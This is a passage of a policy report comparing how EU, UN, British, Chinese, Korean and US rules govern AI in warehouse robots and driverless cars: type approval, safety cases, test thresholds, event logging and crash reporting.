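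The high-risk duties are more likely to apply in a warehouse, because Annex III also covers AI that assigns tasks to workers based on their behaviour or monitors their performance. If the software coordinating the robots also assigns jobs to human pickers based on how fast each person works, it is likely to be high-risk and subject to the full set of duties from December 2027. The company would then have to keep logs of how the system treated its workers, but the AI Act would not require it to record a robot's collision with a worker.

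### How much did the new definition of "safety component" change?

The amendment changed less than the debate about it suggests, at least for machines that move. It tied a "safety function" to the purpose the provider intends, but kept the failure test from the original Act.

Under the draft guidelines, authorities would determine a system's intended purpose from its instructions, technical documentation and sales material. The failure test depends on how the system is built and what happens when it goes wrong. Failures include missed detections, late outputs and performance that drifts over time, but the danger must be more than theoretical. A two-tonne car or a robot carrying a shelf of paint tins will meet this test however it is marketed.

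The change could matter for property. The general definition mentions property, but Article 6(1b), which brings efficiency and convenience software back in if its failure would be dangerous, refers only to "health and safety". It is therefore doubtful whether Article 6(1b) covers software that stacks pallets efficiently in a sealed area, where a failure could damage only other pallets. Leaving such software out seems reasonable for a law about serious harm.

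### Which machines are still in Section A?

Section A still lists the laws on medical devices, toys, lifts, pleasure boats and equipment for explosive atmospheres, among others. A surgical robot is a medical device, so if its AI is high-risk, the AI Act's duties apply directly to its manufacturer. The table shows how the duties would reach different machines, assuming each qualifies as high-risk.

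| Machine | Product law | Section | How the AI Act's duties would reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical robot | Medical devices | A | Directly, from 2 August 2028 |
| Self-steering pleasure boat | Recreational craft | A | Directly, from 2 August 2028 |
| Warehouse robot | Machinery | B | Through new machinery rules, due by 2 August 2028 |
| Driverless taxi | Motor vehicles | B | Through future vehicle rules, with no deadline |
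| Driverless tractor | Farm vehicles | B | Through future farm-vehicle rules, with no deadline |
| Drone | Civil aviation | B | Through future aviation rules, with no deadline |

Some machines fall under laws in both Section A and Section B. An inspection robot for an oil refinery is machinery, which is in Section B, but it is also equipment for explosive atmospheres, which is in Section A. The amendment covers Section A products that also have an Annex III use, but it has no express rule for products that belong to both sections. The manufacturer would cite Article 2(2), which on its wording removes the duties for anything related to a Section B product. An authority could answer that legislators deliberately left explosive-atmosphere equipment in Section A and can't have meant to exempt it this way. The authority's argument is stronger on purpose but weaker on the text. The same problem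 could arise for surgical robots, which are both machines and medical devices.

### What replaces the duties

The amendment requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts that add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. These acts must apply by 2 August 2028, when the AI Act's own duties begin for Section A products. They must reflect the relevant requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act, which covers risk management, data, documentation, logging, instructions, oversight and accuracy. They must also reflect Article 17 on quality management, Article 19 on keeping logs, Article 72 on monitoring after sale and Article 73 on serious incidents. The level of protection must be consistent with the AI Act's.

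Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers that follow the AI Act's standards are presumed to comply, so they should not have to wait for a second set.

The arrangement still has weak points. The word "relevant" leaves the Commission some choice about what to copy. Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act within two months of receiving it, or four if they extend the period. If the Commission is late, as it was with its classification guidelines, the AI Act's duties do not return in the meantime, because Article 2(2) applies whether or not the new machinery rules exist.

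The list also leaves out the AI Act's duties for deployers, so the warehouse's owner would not have to assign trained overseers or keep logs for six months, although workplace safety law may require something similar. The AI Act's fines are not on the list either. A manufacturer who broke the new rules would face whatever penalties its member state has set for breaches of machinery law.

The EU requires much less for vehicles. Under the European Commission's *Article 107*, the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 "shall be taken into account" when the Commission adopts certain delegated acts on AI safety components under the type-approval regulation. The European Commission's *Article 109* uses the same words for implementing acts under the vehicle safety regulation, the basis for the approval rules for driverless cars. The European Commission's *Article 103* repeats them for farm vehicles.

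Neither vehicle provision has a deadline. They take effect only when the Commission writes a new rule, which they don't oblige it to do. The provisions leave out quality management, log retention, monitoring after sale and incident reporting, because those duties are outside Section 2. "Taken into account" is also weaker than "reflected". The Commission has to consider the requirements, but it could presumably give its reasons and leave some out. According to the amendment's preamble, the Section B laws will incorporate requirements matching Articles 8 to 15 "in due course". This is evidence of what legislators expect, but it sets no enforceable date.

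No vehicle act appears to have taken the AI Act into account yet. The European Commission last amended the approval rules for driverless vehicles on 3 March 2026, almost five months before Article 109 began to apply, so it had no duty to consider the AI Act. The part of the draft preamble reproduced by Europalov, a Norwegian database of EU law, gives automated parking and alignment with United Nations vehicle rules as the reasons for the amendment. Article 107 concerns more technical measures. One example of the type, a delegated act on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, adds driver-assistance systems to the table of requirements for vehicles that companies make in unlimited numbers. The next change of either kind will be the first test of what "taken into account" means.

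### Double regulation or a gap?

Manufacturers argue for Section B because they say two laws would make them do the same work twice without making their products safer. A company that makes driverless taxis already shows an approval authority its hazard analysis and reports injuries from collisions. If it also had to comply with the AI Act, it would need a second set of risk documents, might have to deal with a second authority, and would have to report the same injury under two definitions and two time limits. The EU accepted this argument for machinery, and the preamble to the amendment gives the risk of overlaps as a reason for the move.

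The best reply is in the same preamble, which describes the AI Act as dealing with risks specific to AI, such as unpredictable behaviour, weak robustness and a lack of transparency, and as complementing product law "without duplicating" it. The Act already allows companies to include their AI risk analysis in the files they keep under product law. If the preamble is right, much of the double work was avoidable, and taking a product out of the Act removes some protection that product law did not provide.

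People who worry about a gap can point to training data. The AI Act's duty to document this data would be very useful to someone investigating why a car failed to recognise a wheelchair. But Articles 107 and 109 don't oblige the Commission to add such a duty to vehicle law, and they set no deadline for doing so.

In its defence, vehicle law is already stricter than the AI Act in other respects. A public authority approves each type of driverless vehicle before sale, and the rules on what the vehicle must record are far more specific than the AI Act's. Moving cars to Section A now would add some useful documents, but it would also create a good deal of confusion about which authority is in charge.

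That defence is convincing in part, because specialist regulators, who understand matters such as braking distances, should write the rules for cars and robots. But this approach only works if they are required to do so, and only the machinery rules come with a list of requirements and a deadline. Legislators could have set the same terms for vehicles in the July 2026 amendment. They corrected the aviation provisions, where the 2024 text had missed several articles, but left the vehicle provisions as vague as before.

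### South Korea, Colorado and Japan

South Korea took the opposite approach. Its AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, places duties on "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that could significantly affect people's lives, physical safety or basic rights and that operates in one of a list of fields. The list includes medical devices and the main operation of vehicles and transport systems, so a driverless taxi easily qualifies. It does not include warehouse robots, though the government can add fields by decree.

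A company responsible for high-impact AI must have a risk management plan, measures to protect users, and people who supervise the system. It must be able to explain the system's results and main criteria as far as technically possible, and keep documents showing the steps the company took. It must also tell users in advance that the service relies on such AI. These duties resemble the EU's but do not include an express duty to report crashes. Companies that take equivalent measures under other laws can count as complying, so the government can avoid double regulation without exempting cars altogether.

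The Korean law has weak penalties. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, less than the price of one driverless taxi. It applies to failures such as not informing users or disobeying a corrective order. A company with no risk management plan would first receive an order to produce one. The government also promised at least a year without fines while companies adapt.

Colorado's 2024 law addresses a different type of harm. It was mainly meant to prevent discrimination by AI that makes or substantially influences "consequential decisions" about people in areas such as jobs, loans, housing, insurance and health care. Legislators have postponed the law and kept reworking it, so its details date quickly, but a car's decision to brake is very different from the decisions on that list. A driverless-taxi company in Denver that used AI to choose between job applicants would have to consider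 the law for its hiring software but could ignore it for its cars.

Japan's 2025 AI Promotion Act covers AI technology in general, so it is broad enough to include driverless cars and robots. But it has no high-risk category and no fines. Companies are expected to cooperate with government policy, and the government can investigate harmful uses of AI and then offer guidance or advice. The binding conditions for a driverless service in Japan come from road traffic law, which has required operators to hold a permit since April 2023.

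## What must the maker of a driverless car show before and after approval?

The EU, Britain and China require a public authority's permission before a driverless car goes on sale or into service, and the United Nations has agreed common rules that countries can adopt. Only the EU's rules fully bind manufacturers in December 2026. The other three sets of rules start in 2027 or need further steps from governments.

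### What the EU allows, and how many

The European Commission's Regulation 2022/1426 covers three uses of driverless vehicles: carrying passengers or goods within a predefined area, running along a predefined route between fixed points, and parking themselves in a car park (automated valet parking). A taxi that serves one district fits the first use. The regulation does not cover a private car that drives itself wherever its owner likes. A feature that keeps the car in its lane but hands control back to a driver comes under a separate UN regulation.

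The EU also limits registrations of each type of driverless vehicle to 1,500 per year across the whole EU. This limit is a condition of the small-series scheme under which the vehicles are sold, which exempts them from some ordinary vehicle rules. In its 2026 amendment, the European Commission announced that it would lift the limit "starting with" valet parking, and added the technical requirements that must be in place first. Robotaxis are still subject to the limit. The limit keeps the possible harm small, but evidence about how a type performs will also accumulate slowly.

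EU approval does not give a vehicle the right to drive on any particular street. Member states can still regulate driverless traffic and local transport services, so an approved taxi could still lack permission to operate in any city. The approval certificate lists the countries and areas where the manufacturer has declared that the system complies with local traffic rules.

### The file and the argument for safety

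The manufacturer begins its application by filing an information document in triplicate, under eleven headings. These include the sensors and maps, the results of the manufacturer's own validation, the uncertainty of those results, and how to read the recorded data. The document also contains a declaration that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks. The whole document becomes part of the approval, so investigators can later check whether a car on the road matches its description.

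The most important part of the file is the safety concept, which describes the measures that keep the vehicle safe in the situations it is designed for. It must cover both faults and dangers that arise when everything is working as designed. For example, the manufacturer must explain what the car does if a camera stops working, such as switching to a backup or stopping. It must also deal with the risk that a working camera dazzled by low sun may miss a pedestrian.

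A hazard analysis supports the safety concept. The manufacturer can work forward from each component's failure to its effects, or back from an accident to its possible causes, and the authority inspects both methods. The analysis must include misuse by passengers, tampering, lost connections, poor maintenance and mistakes by remote staff. It must also cover how the system makes decisions in an emergency. The regulation forbids the system to weigh lives by personal characteristics when it cannot avoid endangering someone, or to put the people inside the car ahead of those outside.

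The manufacturer sets its own acceptance criteria for safety, taking into account accident data and the performance of careful human drivers. The figure suggested in a footnote is one death per ten million hours of operation. If a company ran a full year's quota of 1,500 taxis for 20 hours a day, they would drive about 11 million hours a year, so the suggested figure amounts to roughly one death a year. The manufacturer may use another measure if it can justify it. It must also show that risk does not rise, overall or in any safety-relevant scenario, compared with manually driven vehicles. Without the scenario test, a company could offset extra collisions with pedestrians against fewer collisions with cars.

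The approval authority spot-checks this work rather than repeating it, to confirm that the argument is "understandable and logical", that the car contains the measures described, and that the validation plans are robust. If satisfied, it accepts the remaining risk for the vehicle's entry into service, but the manufacturer stays responsible for safety throughout the system's life.

### Auditing the company

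The EU also requires a safety management system, because a company that submits a good file could still neglect its cars a year later. This system consists of the processes, training and tools the company uses to manage safety from design to scrapping. The company must be able to collect data on incidents, find safety gaps once the cars are on the road and update the cars if necessary. It must also show that independent internal auditors check these processes regularly, for example every two years.

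The authority audits the system and issues a certificate valid for up to three years. It may check again at any time, and it must withdraw the certificate if it discovers major failings that the company does not immediately address. A company that loses its certificate can also lose the vehicle's approval. This is probably the strongest sanction in the regulation, because an authority can use it against a badly run company before a car has hurt anyone.

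Software updates are a harder case because the manufacturer is the first to judge whether an update matters to the regulation. The manufacturer must give the approved software an identification number or declare the versions in use, and it must change a unit's identification when an update alters the unit's function in a way that matters to the regulation. It must also report sensor changes to the authority, which then assesses them. These rules give investigators a version history that the AI Act does not guarantee for exempt systems.

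### Tests with pass marks

A breach is easiest to prove in the scenario tests, because some of them set numerical limits. The system must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h when the car is travelling at up to 60 km/h. For cyclists, the crossing speed is 15 km/h. If something hides the person from view, the car must reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h.

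Another rule concerns vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians that move into the car's path. Time to collision is the number of seconds until impact if nobody changes speed. The system must avoid the crash whenever the time to collision is above

TTC = v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2

where v is the difference in speed, β the maximum braking, ρ the delay before braking starts and τ the time braking takes to reach full strength. For an ordinary driverless car, the regulation assumes braking of 6 m/s², a delay of 0.1 seconds and a build-up of 0.3 seconds. If the car is closing at 60 km/h, the threshold is 1.64 seconds. For a shuttle with standing passengers and another vehicle cutting in, it is 3.63 seconds, because the regulation assumes braking of only 2.4 m/s² so that people inside do not fall. A car that cuts in three seconds ahead is therefore one that the taxi must avoid and the shuttle need not. The duty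 applies in all weather, but only if the other road user was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before cutting in.

The authority must conduct or witness a minimum set of physical tests, where relevant to the vehicle's operating conditions. In one, a dummy pedestrian crosses the lane with an object such as a ball or a shopping bag nearby. In another, the car turns right across the path of a cyclist. The car must also pass over a manhole lid or a small branch without braking hard, because needless emergency stops are dangerous. The authority chooses the combinations of speed, position and road curvature, which makes it harder for a company to prepare the car only for the tests.

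Simulation can cover what these tests leave out but cannot replace them. The manufacturer must document the data behind its simulator, compare the results with reality and estimate the uncertainty. One sentence about the competence of the simulation staff is so poorly drafted that it could bar the authority either from overruling the manufacturer's judgment or from relying on it.

The crossing rule could help the pedestrian whose leg the taxi broke more than the safety concept could. If she was walking normally in plain view and the taxi was travelling below 60 km/h, the system should have avoided her. To apply the rule, the authority would only need the speeds, the lines of sight and proof that the system was driving.

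### What the car must record

The log of 17 kinds of event does not record speed. Speed has to come from the event data recorder, a separate crash recorder that European law requires in ordinary cars. If a driverless vehicle has one, anyone reading it through the standard diagnostic port must also be able to retrieve the driving system's log entries from the 30 seconds before the recorder triggered. But a crash recorder typically triggers when speed changes sharply or an airbag deploys, and hitting a pedestrian may cause neither.

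The combined extract also leaves out the date, the time of day and anything else that identifies the car or its owner. It gives times only as intervals between each entry and the trigger. This protects privacy when researchers collect data from many crashes, but a lawyer would need other evidence to show which crash the data came from.

The full log contains the date, time and position. The manufacturer must protect it against tampering, explain how to access it, and keep it readable after a serious impact or a loss of power. These requirements do not settle whether the log can explain why the car acted as it did.

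### What the maker reports after approval

The duty to notify authorities "without delay" covers more than injuries. A collision is also critical if any vehicle's airbag deploys or if damage exceeds "a certain threshold", which the regulation does not specify. Other events go into reports with fixed deadlines:

| Event | Report within one month, if the maker needs to remedy it | Yearly report |
|---|---|---|
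| Critical collision known to the maker | Yes | Yes |
| Driving outside the operational design domain | Yes | Yes |
| Failure to reach a safe stop when necessary | Yes | Yes |
| Newly identified dangerous scenario | Yes, if the maker modified the system because of an unreasonable risk | Yes |
| Communication or cybersecurity problem | No | Yes |
| Contact with a remote operator about a major failure | No | Yes |
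| User error or misuse | No | Yes |
| System failure leading to a request for human help | No | Yes |
| Maintenance problem or tampering | No | Yes |

In the yearly report, the manufacturer must show that the system performs consistently with its pre-launch assessment, and explain how it has dealt with any significant new problems. This is the right test because it compares what was promised with how the system actually performs, but the manufacturer writes the comparison itself.

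The reporting duty is weak for near misses. The regulation defines an emergency manoeuvre that prevents a collision as a reportable occurrence, but the list of reportable occurrences does not include such manoeuvres. If a taxi swerves and narrowly misses a cyclist, the authority could argue that the list gives only examples, while a company that preferred not to report the incident could point to the omission. The words "known to the manufacturer" create a similar problem when a separate taxi company runs the cars, although the manufacturer's safety management system must include a way of collecting incident data.

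### The UN rules: adopted in June, not yet all in force

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted two texts with closely matching technical requirements but different legal effects. The press often treated them as one text.

Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) has been in the UN's Global Registry since that day. According to the meeting record in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page in a database of vehicle regulations, twelve parties voted for it, including the EU, the United States, China, Japan and Britain, while Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained. GTR 26 does not bind any manufacturer directly. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country in the underlying agreement is expected to start adopting some or all of such a regulation into national law, and a country that finds it can't do so gives written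 reasons.

UN Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. It belongs to a 1958 agreement under which countries recognise one another's type approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified the agreement's members of the draft on 30 July and gave them six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth do so, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force on the same day, probably at the end of January 2027. It will not bind a country that objects or that gives notice that it does not intend to apply it from that date. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported in June that the new rules would take effect in roughly one month, and Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* repeated this, but for Regulation 185, only the objection period began about a month after the vote.

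### What the UN rules require

Both texts centre on the safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the draft, contrasts this approach with a single clear-cut measure of performance. The manufacturer must support its case with virtual, track and road tests, and have an audited safety management system covering the driving system's whole life. Japan's representative told the forum that the rules rely more on these elements and on monitoring after sale than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

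The system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. *The UN GTR for ADS*, a guide by the software security company AUTOCRYPT, describes the requirement as preventing deaths and injuries that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. A competent-driver benchmark could be stricter than the EU's comparison with manually driven vehicles, because the human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A driverless taxi slightly safer than that average could still be worse than a competent driver. Crash statistics do not separate competent drivers from the rest, so the manufacturer will have to work out the benchmark before it can show that its system meets it.

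Under the draft described in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, manufacturers must report critical and significant occurrences after sale. The vehicle must also have a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD), which records safety-relevant events. Recommendations summarised by GlobalAutoRegs include time-stamped entries for events such as a feature switching on or leaving its operating conditions, and continuous data on the vehicle's motion and sensors around a collision. If the final rules include the continuous data, investigators will get considerably more information than the EU's list of events provides.

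The UN rules also cover more features and vehicles than the EU's. They apply whether or not a feature needs a person ready to take over, and Regulation 185 includes some light vehicles as well as cars, buses and lorries.

Under mutual recognition, a country may receive a driverless car whose safety case its own officials have not read. During the negotiations, Switzerland asked whether a provision on the competence of approval authorities applied to countries that only receive an approved vehicle. Britain's representative answered that it applied only to the authority granting the approval. This makes sense if the aim is to avoid repeating work, but after a crash in the receiving country, the officials with the file and the expertise may be abroad.

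Governments have already started listing problems in the text. In working papers from September and October 2026 collected by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), Britain identified requirements with no specific provisions for assessing them, and assessment provisions that match no requirement. This is a serious defect for enforcement because a manufacturer can claim it complied and the authority has no agreed way to test the claim. Britain also suggested considering new requirements for what a vehicle must do when the remote help it expects does not arrive. The EU's regulation already includes the absence of a remote operator in its tests.

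Another British paper considers approving the driving system separately from the car. A software company could then go through one audit and sell its system to several carmakers. The paper warns that companies might withhold information from each other and that legal responsibility could become unclear. Japan has raised the problem that the cause of an accident is hard to find when a single AI model does everything from perception to decision.

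A working group will continue until about 2029, and draft guidance explains the requirements with examples. The motoring federation FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) described the rules as the beginning of an evolving framework rather than a definitive validation of the technology. That seems right, and is a reason to give an early approval limited weight.

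### Britain: a company that answers for the driving

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 focuses on who is responsible and whether they tell the truth. The transport secretary must authorise a vehicle before it may legally drive itself. Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company that is responsible for how the vehicle drives and may be the carmaker or the software developer. The company must be of good repute, financially sound and able to meet its obligations. While the system is driving, the Act protects a person in the driver's seat from prosecution for most offences that arise from how the car drives.

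The vehicle must be able to drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring it. Ministers must publish safety principles designed to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act leaves most of the detail to regulations, including much of what a company must file. The Department for Transport plans to issue guidance on what makes a safety case sufficient.

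The Act's requirements on information are much firmer. The government can make collecting and sharing safety data a condition of authorisation, and the company must nominate an individual responsible for the information it provides. Officials can also demand information by formal notice.

A company can be guilty of a crime if it gives false or misleading safety information or withholds information it should have provided. It has a defence if it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. Individuals, including the nominated individual, can also be liable. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or 14 years for an aggravated offence involving death or serious injury.

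This gives people a stronger reason to tell the truth than the AI Act's fines on companies do. A British manager who knows that the system misses pedestrians at dusk risks prison by hiding it. Prosecutors would still have to prove what the company knew or should have provided, which will be easier if the regulations specify which data the company must keep.

The government plans to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027. It brought forward the permits for driverless taxi and bus services to allow pilots from spring 2026, so some vehicles can carry passengers before the main authorisation scheme exists.

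### China: a mandatory national standard

China's mandatory national standard on the safety of automated driving systems, GB 44721-2026, applies from July 2027. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China's representative told the UN working party in January 2026 that the national rule was based on the draft GTR, with "additional and more detailed provisions". Manufacturers can therefore expect the same main elements (a safety management system, a safety case and monitoring after sale) but less freedom in how they demonstrate safety. A separate mandatory standard for the data recorder, GB 44497-2024, took effect in January 2026.

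Chinese law forbids companies to make, sell or import products that do not meet mandatory standards. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology decides which vehicle models may enter the market, so it is the main reader of the manufacturer's evidence. Under the Product Quality Law, authorities can confiscate products that breach mandatory safety standards and fine the company up to three times the products' value. For 1,000 cars worth 200,000 yuan each, the fine could reach 600 million yuan.

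### The four sets of rules compared

| Rules | What the maker files | Who reads it | What the public sees | What a breach can cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2022/1426, in force | Information document, safety concept, validation results, incident and yearly reports | The approval authority; other authorities and the Commission receive reports | No file or report that the regulation requires anyone to publish | Loss of approval, national penalties, Commission fines of up to €30,000 per vehicle |
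| UN Regulation 185, not in force, and GTR 26, which needs national law | Safety case, evidence about the management system, in-service reports | The authority granting approval, or whichever body national law names | Probably little beyond the rules themselves | Loss of approval under Regulation 185; otherwise whatever national law provides |
| Britain's 2024 Act, full scheme planned for the second half of 2027 | Evidence for authorisation, safety data, answers to official notices | The transport secretary and government agencies | Safety principles, a register of authorisations, government reports on performance | Suspension or loss of authorisation, fines, prison for individuals |
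| China's GB 44721-2026, from July 2027 | Evidence that the model meets the standard | The industry ministry | The standard and the list of approved models | A ban on sale, confiscation, fines of up to three times the products' value |

The EU's general type-approval regulation lets the Commission impose fines for vehicles that do not comply. For a full year's quota of 1,500 taxis, the fines could reach €45 million. That is a serious deterrent for a start-up, but a large group would risk far more under the AI Act. A late crash report does not by itself make a vehicle non-compliant, so the penalty for late reporting probably depends on national law.

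The certificate for an EU approval lists documents in the authority's file that "can be obtained upon request", but does not state who may request them. A victim's lawyer should try, although the manufacturer keeps the confidential hazard analysis on its own premises.

### What the AI Act would add

The EU's vehicle rules already match or exceed several of the AI Act's duties. The safety concept covers risk management, the operating manual covers instructions, and the safety management system covers much of what a quality management system would. The vehicle rules also state when the car must avoid a pedestrian, whereas the AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The UN rules have the same main parts but fewer pass criteria, and China's standard probably falls between the EU and UN rules. Britain's Act could support all these duties, but most of them depend on regulations and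 guidance.

The clearest omission in EU vehicle law is training data. A manufacturer must trace the data it used to validate its simulator, but has no similar duty for the data that trained the driving model. It must document data processing only if the system keeps learning. Article 10 of the AI Act would require a provider to examine its training data for gaps and for biases that could affect safety.

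The Netherlands has proposed a remedy at the UN, an "AI management system" outlined in a paper from October 2026. It would run alongside the existing safety and cybersecurity systems and cover the data life cycle, model development and change control. Authorities would audit the company's processes instead of testing each model, and the company would not need a new approval for every model update. This would fill much of the gap for regulators. It might do less for a victim, who needs to know about the particular model in the car that hit them.

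The EU's vehicle rules are more specific than the AI Act about what must be logged, but they lack the Act's six-month minimum for keeping the logs. A British regulation could require both the specific content and the minimum period.

The vehicle rules depart altogether from the AI Act on human oversight. The EU regulation makes a remote operator optional, and British law defines self-driving as driving with no person monitoring the vehicle in order to intervene. A duty to let people oversee the system effectively would have to mean something different for these vehicles, perhaps supervising a fleet.

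The AI Act's incident rules would add fixed deadlines to the existing EU duty to notify "without delay". They would also cover breaches of fundamental rights. A taxi service that systematically failed to pick up disabled passengers might never cause a reportable collision, so the vehicle rules could miss it.

The EU's vehicle regulation mainly addresses the manufacturer and places few direct duties on the company running the taxis. The AI Act's duties for deployers would fill part of that gap. Member states can impose similar duties through their own transport laws, and Britain's Act provides for licensing companies that operate vehicles with no user in charge. Without such rules, the authority that approved a taxi would have little power over an operator who ignored the manufacturer's manual and sent the taxi out in snow.

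## What must companies tell American regulators and the public?

American manufacturers certify their own cars, so the federal regulator, NHTSA, has no safety concept or test results on file when a driverless car hits somebody. It learns about these cars mainly from companies' crash reports. States can ask for more information, as California does.

### The federal crash-reporting order

NHTSA first issued its Standing General Order on crash reporting in 2021. The current version, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and covers automated driving systems (ADS) and Level 2 driver assistance. NHTSA's older "early warning" reports were of little use for either. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, a 2026 filing with the White House budget office, explains that those reports arrive only quarterly, depend on somebody alleging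 a defect, and do not identify which vehicles had automation.

The order binds only the companies on its list, of which there were 106 at the time of the filing. They include carmakers, suppliers of driving software and operators of driverless fleets. Private owners, dealers and government bodies have no duty to report. A start-up has to report only once NHTSA has added it to the list and served it with the order.

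A listed company must report a crash on a public road that meets one of the harm criteria if the automation was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. The 30-second window stops a company from leaving out a crash on the grounds that the system handed control back to the driver just before impact. A crash counts even if the car itself hit nothing, for example if it allegedly braked in a way that made another driver hit a cyclist.

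The deadline runs from the day the company has "notice" of the crash, which can come from a news story, a customer's complaint or a lawsuit. The company can't wait until it has verified the facts, but it doesn't have to go looking for them. After it files a report, it only has to pass on what else it learns.

The 2025 amendment changed the deadlines and the criteria:

| Result of the crash | Before June 2025 | Now |
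|---|---|---|
| Death, or someone taken to hospital | 1 day, with an update within 10 days | 5 days |
| Pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | 1 day if involved in the crash | 5 days if struck |
| Airbag deployment | 5 days | 5 days |
| Vehicle towed away, ADS on | 5 days | 5 days |
| Vehicle towed away, Level 2 on | 5 days | No report |
| Any other crash with an ADS on | Monthly | Monthly, if damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved |

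If the driverless taxi in the earlier example had broken the pedestrian's leg in Phoenix instead of a European city, its operator would have five days to report the crash to NHTSA. Nobody would have to report a crash in which another driver bumped the taxi at a red light and did $600 of damage.

### What the amendment gave up

The amendment was one of the first two steps under a federal framework for automated vehicles announced in April 2025, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The other opened a programme of exemptions from safety standards to American-built vehicles. NHTSA's chief counsel said the changes would let companies "spend less time on unnecessary process", FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025) reported. Some people had expected the new administration to repeal the order. The law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous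 Vehicles* concluded that the order's basic structure had survived but that some of the duties were significantly lighter.

NHTSA estimates that companies will now spend 19,208 hours a year on reporting, 39% fewer than the 31,319 under the previous version. Not all of the reduction comes from the amendment. NHTSA attributes 5,639 hours of it to categories of work that it abolished, and the rest partly to more experienced staff and better estimates.

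The new total is small for an industry of this size. NHTSA assumes that each report takes two hours at a labour cost of about $126 an hour, so a report costs roughly $250 and the whole order about $2.4 million a year, shared among some 110 companies. Even that may be too high, because NHTSA's estimate allows for 5,425 reportable ADS crashes a year. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for legislators, counted only 927 crashes reported by driverless-car companies in the previous 12 months.

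Dropping the one-day deadline was reasonable. Companies had to keep staff available on weekends and holidays to meet it, while NHTSA often did not follow up for several days. The agency also found that most companies contacted it directly after a particularly serious crash.

Some of the other changes do more harm than good. Companies no longer have to confirm that they had no crashes in a given month, so a month without a report can now mean either that there were no crashes or that the company forgot to report one. When a carmaker and a software supplier both know about a crash, only one of them has to report it unless the other has materially different information. NHTSA says the duplicate reports were confusing and rarely useful, but they also let the agency compare the two companies' accounts.

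A company must amend a five-day report if it receives materially new information about certain listed items, including the severity of injuries and the narrative of the crash, but the list does not include whether the car was inside its operational design domain. If a company first answers "unknown" and later discovers that its taxi was driving in weather it was not designed for, it has to amend the report only if the discovery also changes one of the listed items. The company would probably have to revise its narrative, but it could dispute that.

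In March 2026, NHTSA asked for public comments on extending the order. It received 14, most of which supported the extension but proposed changes, and it made no changes. The order runs for three years from its issue, until April 2028. NHTSA had planned to replace it with a permanent rule, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements*, but in 2026 it was still renewing the temporary order.

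### What outsiders can work out from the data

NHTSA publishes the reports every month as spreadsheets that anyone can download. They list the company, the vehicle model, the month, the type of road, what the car hit and how badly people were hurt. Codes link reports of the same crash, or crashes involving the same vehicle. The data is enough to count crashes and sort them by severity. For example, the California State Assembly's paper cites 218 injury crashes involving driverless-car companies since 2021, of which seven were serious.

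Nobody can calculate a crash rate from these files alone. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the web page that hosts the data, states that companies need not reveal how many vehicles they run or how far they drive. Suppose one company reports 40 crashes after driving 20 million miles, and another reports 10 after driving one million. The second company has fewer crashes but five times the crash rate, at ten per million miles compared with two. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, publishes its own mileage, but the order does not require companies to do so.

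Requiring companies to report mileage would be the easiest way to improve the order. Companies that run driverless fleets already know how far their cars drive, and they could submit a monthly figure in minutes.

Comparisons between makers of driver-assistance systems are even less reliable. Some manufacturers receive data from the car when an airbag goes off. Others learn of a crash only if the owner complains, and the owner may not mention that the system was on. A manufacturer whose cars report crashes automatically can therefore look more dangerous than one that relies on complaints. Driverless fleets have less of this problem because their operators monitor them closely.

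The public files also omit the day of the crash and the last six characters of the vehicle's identification number, to protect privacy. The injured pedestrian could probably still identify her crash by the company, month and description, unless the company had claimed the description as confidential.

### Three fields that companies can hide

NHTSA decided that most of the form can't contain confidential business information, because police reports and public crash databases already reveal similar facts. Companies can claim confidentiality for only three fields: the version of the automation, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the narrative. Outsiders would most want to read these fields, because without them the public knows that a car hit a pedestrian but not which software was driving, whether the car should have been there, or what it did.

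To claim confidentiality, a company ticks a box beside the field and sends NHTSA's lawyers a letter justifying the claim. In the narrative, it must bracket the specific words it wants to hide, and NHTSA asks companies to keep these claims "narrowly tailored". The agency then withholds the text until its chief counsel decides whether the claim is valid. The order sets no deadline for that decision, so even a weak claim can keep a narrative out of the public files for a long time.

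In the 2025 data, Tesla used this right to keep the narratives of its robotaxi crashes confidential, while Waymo generally disclosed its own. Readers could therefore learn that a Waymo car was stationary when a van reversed into it, but not whether a Tesla in a similar crash was stationary, turning or at fault.

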